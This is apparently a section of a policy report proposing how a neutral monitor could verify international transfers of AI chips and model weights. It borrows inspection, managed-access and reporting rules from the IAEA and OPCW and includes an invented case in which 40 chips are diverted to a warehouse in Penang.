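The IAEA describes states' declarations as the basis of its verification work. A monitor can check declarations only against records from someone else. For chips, it would need the manufacturer's serial numbers and sales records, shipping and customs documents, and electricity bills from the power company. For weights, it would need storage and network logs that the developer can't edit, and a record of each time a key-management service unlocked the files.

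Cloud companies would have to tell the monitor who each large customer is, who its ultimate parent is, how much computing power it rents and when. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would make providers of computing power check who their customers are, while seven include a register of chip locations and six would track production. Five call for reports on how much computing power companies use, which are less helpful if the monitor doesn't know who the user is.

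A buyer that diverts chips may wait for scrutiny to ease before selling them, so all these companies should keep their records for at least five years, as the IAEA requires for nuclear material.

### Routine, short-notice and special inspections

A routine inspection could come with a week's notice. Inspectors would check a random sample of serial numbers, read the records and have the operator recalculate the hashes of stored weights. Operators would want a limit on such visits, and INFCIRC/153 offers a useful model. For plants with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, it generally caps routine inspection at 30 × √E person-days a year, where E is the amount of material in effective kilograms. Quadrupling the material from 400 to 1,600 effective kilograms therefore only doubles the cap, from 600 to 1,200 person-days. The limit for data centres could rise even more slowly, because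 the number of random checks needed hardly depends on the number of chips.

If the records don't match, the monitor needs to visit a declared site within 24 hours, or within two hours if its staff are already on site. The host government would have to keep the visit secret from the operator until the inspectors arrive. By contrast, the OPCW gives the US government 120 hours' notice before inspecting certain industrial chemical sites, and US federal regulations (eCFR) require the government to inform the owner in writing within six hours. Almost five days' warning does little harm when inspectors are examining large chemical equipment, but it would be far too long for chips. For weights, even two hours is too long because an operator can delete a file in seconds, so the monitor depends on logs that the operator can't alter or delete.

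A monitor would need a right to special inspections of undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for this than INFCIRC/153 because it doesn't let a state refuse an inspection merely by withholding agreement. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections. For chips, the maximum time between notice and access should be cut from five days to about one, and the exits should be watched from the moment the operator hears of the visit.

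Governments should be able to object to individual inspectors, but not during an emergency. They could remove names from a standing list once a year. Removals would have to be limited, because so few people can judge whether a developer's storage logs are complete.

### Managed access in a data centre

The operator of a chemical plant is allowed to cover its computers during an inspection, but inspectors at a data centre would need to see the computers. The data centre's operator could still turn off the screens, hide customers' names and cover networking equipment that isn't in question. The inspectors would then choose racks at random and read the serial numbers on the chips.

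When checking weights, the inspectors would learn only whether two hashes matched, just as chemists may learn only whether a listed substance is present. The operator could keep contracts and floor plans in a locked cabinet on site, where inspectors could examine them but not take them away. Both the nuclear and the chemical rules allow this for some sensitive documents.

An operator might have a good reason to refuse to open a rack, such as its use by a military customer. The operator should then have to offer other evidence, such as the rack's power use and purchase records. The monitor's report would have to state how many racks the inspectors couldn't open. If 50 of 1,000 racks stay shut, the monitor can't certify that all the chips are there.

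OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. AI inspectors would need similar agreements, even though a monitor of transfers would seldom have to see code.

### From a discrepancy to a report

Most discrepancies will have ordinary explanations, so the monitor needs a way to resolve them before it alarms anyone. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has up to ten days to answer a request for clarification, which is too slow when chips may already be in transit. Three days for a written answer, followed by a short-notice visit if the answer is unsatisfactory, would be more suitable. If the monitor suspects from the records that chips are leaving the country, it should be able to visit without first asking for a written answer.

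A second team should repeat the count. The monitor's report should follow the IAEA's practice of stating how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. If forty chips are unaccounted for, the report should say so without accusing the operator of smuggling them. Another team can test the count, but the monitor may have no evidence of who took the chips or why.

A neutral monitor would have to send its findings to both ends of a transfer. The OPCW, which sends challenge inspection reports to all its members, is a closer model for this than the IAEA, which tells the inspected state its results and can give details to its Board but may not pass them to other governments. The operator could see a draft first and identify trade secrets. The OPCW has a similar step: the inspected state gets a draft within 20 days of a challenge inspection, and the OPCW decides which changes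 to accept before it finishes the report by day 30. An AI monitor should send an urgent finding to both governments on the day the second team confirms it, and issue the full report and a public summary later.

### An invented transfer

Suppose a data-centre company in Johor, Malaysia, buys 10,000 H200s from a distributor in Singapore. A developer in Texas will use them to run a new model with a trillion weights, stored in a 1-terabyte file. BIS has granted a licence for the chips, and all three countries have signed an agreement with a neutral monitor.

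On 1 March 2027, the distributor and the Johor company file separate notices. The chips have a total TPP of 158 million, 13 times the threshold. They will fill 1,250 servers and draw about 12.8 megawatts at full load. The monitor finds 16 of the serial numbers in another customer's declaration. The distributor discovers that a clerk copied the wrong lines and corrects its notice the next day.

Packing begins on 15 March. Inspectors in Singapore check 299 chips chosen at random, which gives them at least a 95% chance of noticing if 100 or more are missing. They find all 299 and seal the crates. On 24 March, another team in Johor finds the seals intact and watches the unpacking. The chips start responding to location checks once they are running.

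The developer registered the building in March, so it can send the weights on 10 April without further delay. The copy takes 13 minutes, and both sites report it the same day. An inspector in Johor watches the site calculate the file's hash, which matches the one from Texas. The monitor can certify that the declared copy arrived, but not that it is the only copy.

In June, the developer needs fewer chips, and the Johor company plans to rent 1,000 of them to a customer from Shenzhen. The rental is above the threshold at 15.8 million TPP, so the company notifies the monitor and applies to BIS for a licence. The monitor informs the American and Malaysian governments and takes no position on whether BIS should grant the licence.

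One weekend in September, 2,000 chips stop responding to location checks. The site's power use falls to 10.2 megawatts, which is what 1,000 servers would draw. The company claims it has switched off 250 servers for repair, but a carrier's records show a delivery of 250 servers to an unregistered warehouse in Penang. The next day, inspectors find the rack spaces in Johor empty.

The agreement allows a special inspection in Penang within 24 hours. Inspectors find 245 servers containing 1,960 chips. Five servers, containing the other 40 chips, are missing. A second team gets the same count, and the monitor reports to both governments that afternoon.

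The missing servers' disks may also hold copies of the weights, and each server has eight H200s, enough to run the model. If the files were encrypted and the key service has no record of a request from outside Johor, those copies are probably useless to whoever has them. If the files weren't encrypted, the monitor must report up to five copies of the weights as unaccounted for, and no inspection can prove that nobody has copied them again.

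The company then has to register the warehouse or return the servers. Nvidia and customs officials receive the 40 serial numbers, so they can recognise the chips if someone asks for repairs or tries to export them. The monitor visits Johor every month for a year. BIS decides whether to refuse the company's next licence application, and Malaysia decides whether to prosecute.

### Which rights depend on consent

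The invented case went smoothly because three governments had agreed to everything in advance. Without such an agreement, the monitor would have to ask for many of these rights one at a time.

| Right | Whose consent the monitor needs |
|---|---|
| Notice from a seller or developer | Its government, which can make notice compulsory by law |
| Notice of later changes | The host government, or the operator under a contract |
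| Records of makers and shippers | Each company, or a government that can order it to hand them over |
| Customer records of cloud companies | The provider or its government, and sometimes the customer |
| Visits to declared sites | The host government, once by treaty or before each visit; the operator, unless the law compels it |
| Special inspection of an undeclared site | The host government; the owner, unless the law compels it |
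| Sharing findings with both ends | Both governments |

A treaty doesn't always remove the need for the owner's consent to an inspection. Under BIS regulations, an OPCW challenge inspection at an American site requires either the owner's consent or a warrant. A government that signed an AI agreement without passing a similar law might be unable to provide the access it had promised.

Contracts can fill some of the gaps. For example, Nvidia could refuse to sell to a data centre that won't admit the monitor. That would be quicker than a treaty, but it would work only as long as the buyer wanted more Nvidia chips, and it wouldn't give the monitor access to a warehouse owned by someone else.

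### Should the monitor be able to block a transfer?

The main disagreement about these powers is whether the monitor should only report transfers or also be able to stop them. INFCIRC/153 does not allow IAEA inspectors to delay a shipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans some transfers, such as those to non-members, but the treaty itself sets those bans rather than leaving them to an inspector's judgement.

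Several AI proposals go further by requiring approval. MIRI's technical body would have to approve every transfer of advanced chips. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient, authorities would by default refuse any transfer of chips to an unmonitored place. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would also require approval before a training run.

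The best argument for letting the monitor block transfers concerns weights. If the monitor learns that a developer is about to send its model to a building with poor security, reporting the transfer afterwards is of little use, since nobody can take the copy back. The argument is weaker for chips, because someone may recover them and they lose value as newer ones come out.

But a monitor that can refuse transfers is much harder to keep neutral. Every refusal would favour one side's companies, so governments would fight over appointments. Countries that might tolerate foreign inspectors counting chips would be less willing to let them decide what domestic companies may buy.

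Delay also costs money. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so 10,000 of them would cost around $310 million. If their useful life is five years, each month of waiting wastes about $5 million. A competitor or a hostile government could exploit that by complaining just before a delivery.

One compromise is for the monitor to issue certificates and for governments to decide what happens when a certificate is missing. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could make a complete notice and intact seals a condition of its licence, and would keep its existing power to block transfers. The monitor would still face political pressure, because a company that needs a certificate has a strong reason to press whoever issues it. But a second team could check the facts the monitor certifies.

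That seems sufficient for chips. For weights, there is a reasonable case for a short hold, perhaps 72 hours, if the recipient's building isn't registered or has failed a security check. The hold would expire unless both governments extended it. A monitor that held part of the encryption key could enforce the hold, but only on encrypted copies, so the hold would mainly stop careless transfers by companies that meant to follow the rules.

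A trial could show whether giving the monitor the power to block transfers is worthwhile. If nearly all the problems inspectors found before a transfer were clerical errors, that power would mostly add delay. If they often found buildings that weren't secure enough for weights, the case for it would be stronger.

### Existing rights and gaps

Various bodies already have some of these rights, but none of those bodies is neutral.

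| Right | US rules | Chinese export rules for AI technology | Company contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before chips move | BIS, if the sale needs a licence | Nobody | Nobody |
| Notice before weights go abroad | BIS, only if it has required a licence | Commerce ministry, through registration | Nobody, as far as published terms show |
| Notice of a new user, place or owner | BIS, in some cases | Commerce ministry, if a foreign entity takes over listed technology | Nvidia will see the location of some cloud companies' chips |
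| Records of makers and shippers | BIS, on request | Nobody | Nobody |
| Records of cloud customers | BIS, through the chip seller | Nobody | Nobody; Anthropic's terms exclude customer data |
| Visits to declared sites | BIS, with the host country's cooperation | Nobody | Nvidia, at some customers' sites; evaluators enter developers' offices for other purposes |
| Unannounced visits | The coordinator at ZTE | Nobody | Nobody, as far as published terms show |
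| Inspection of undeclared sites abroad without fresh consent | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| A complete list of copies of a model's weights | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, as far as published terms show |
| Findings sent to both governments | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Power to block a transfer | BIS, by refusing a licence | Commerce ministry, under the draft catalogue | A supplier can refuse to sell |
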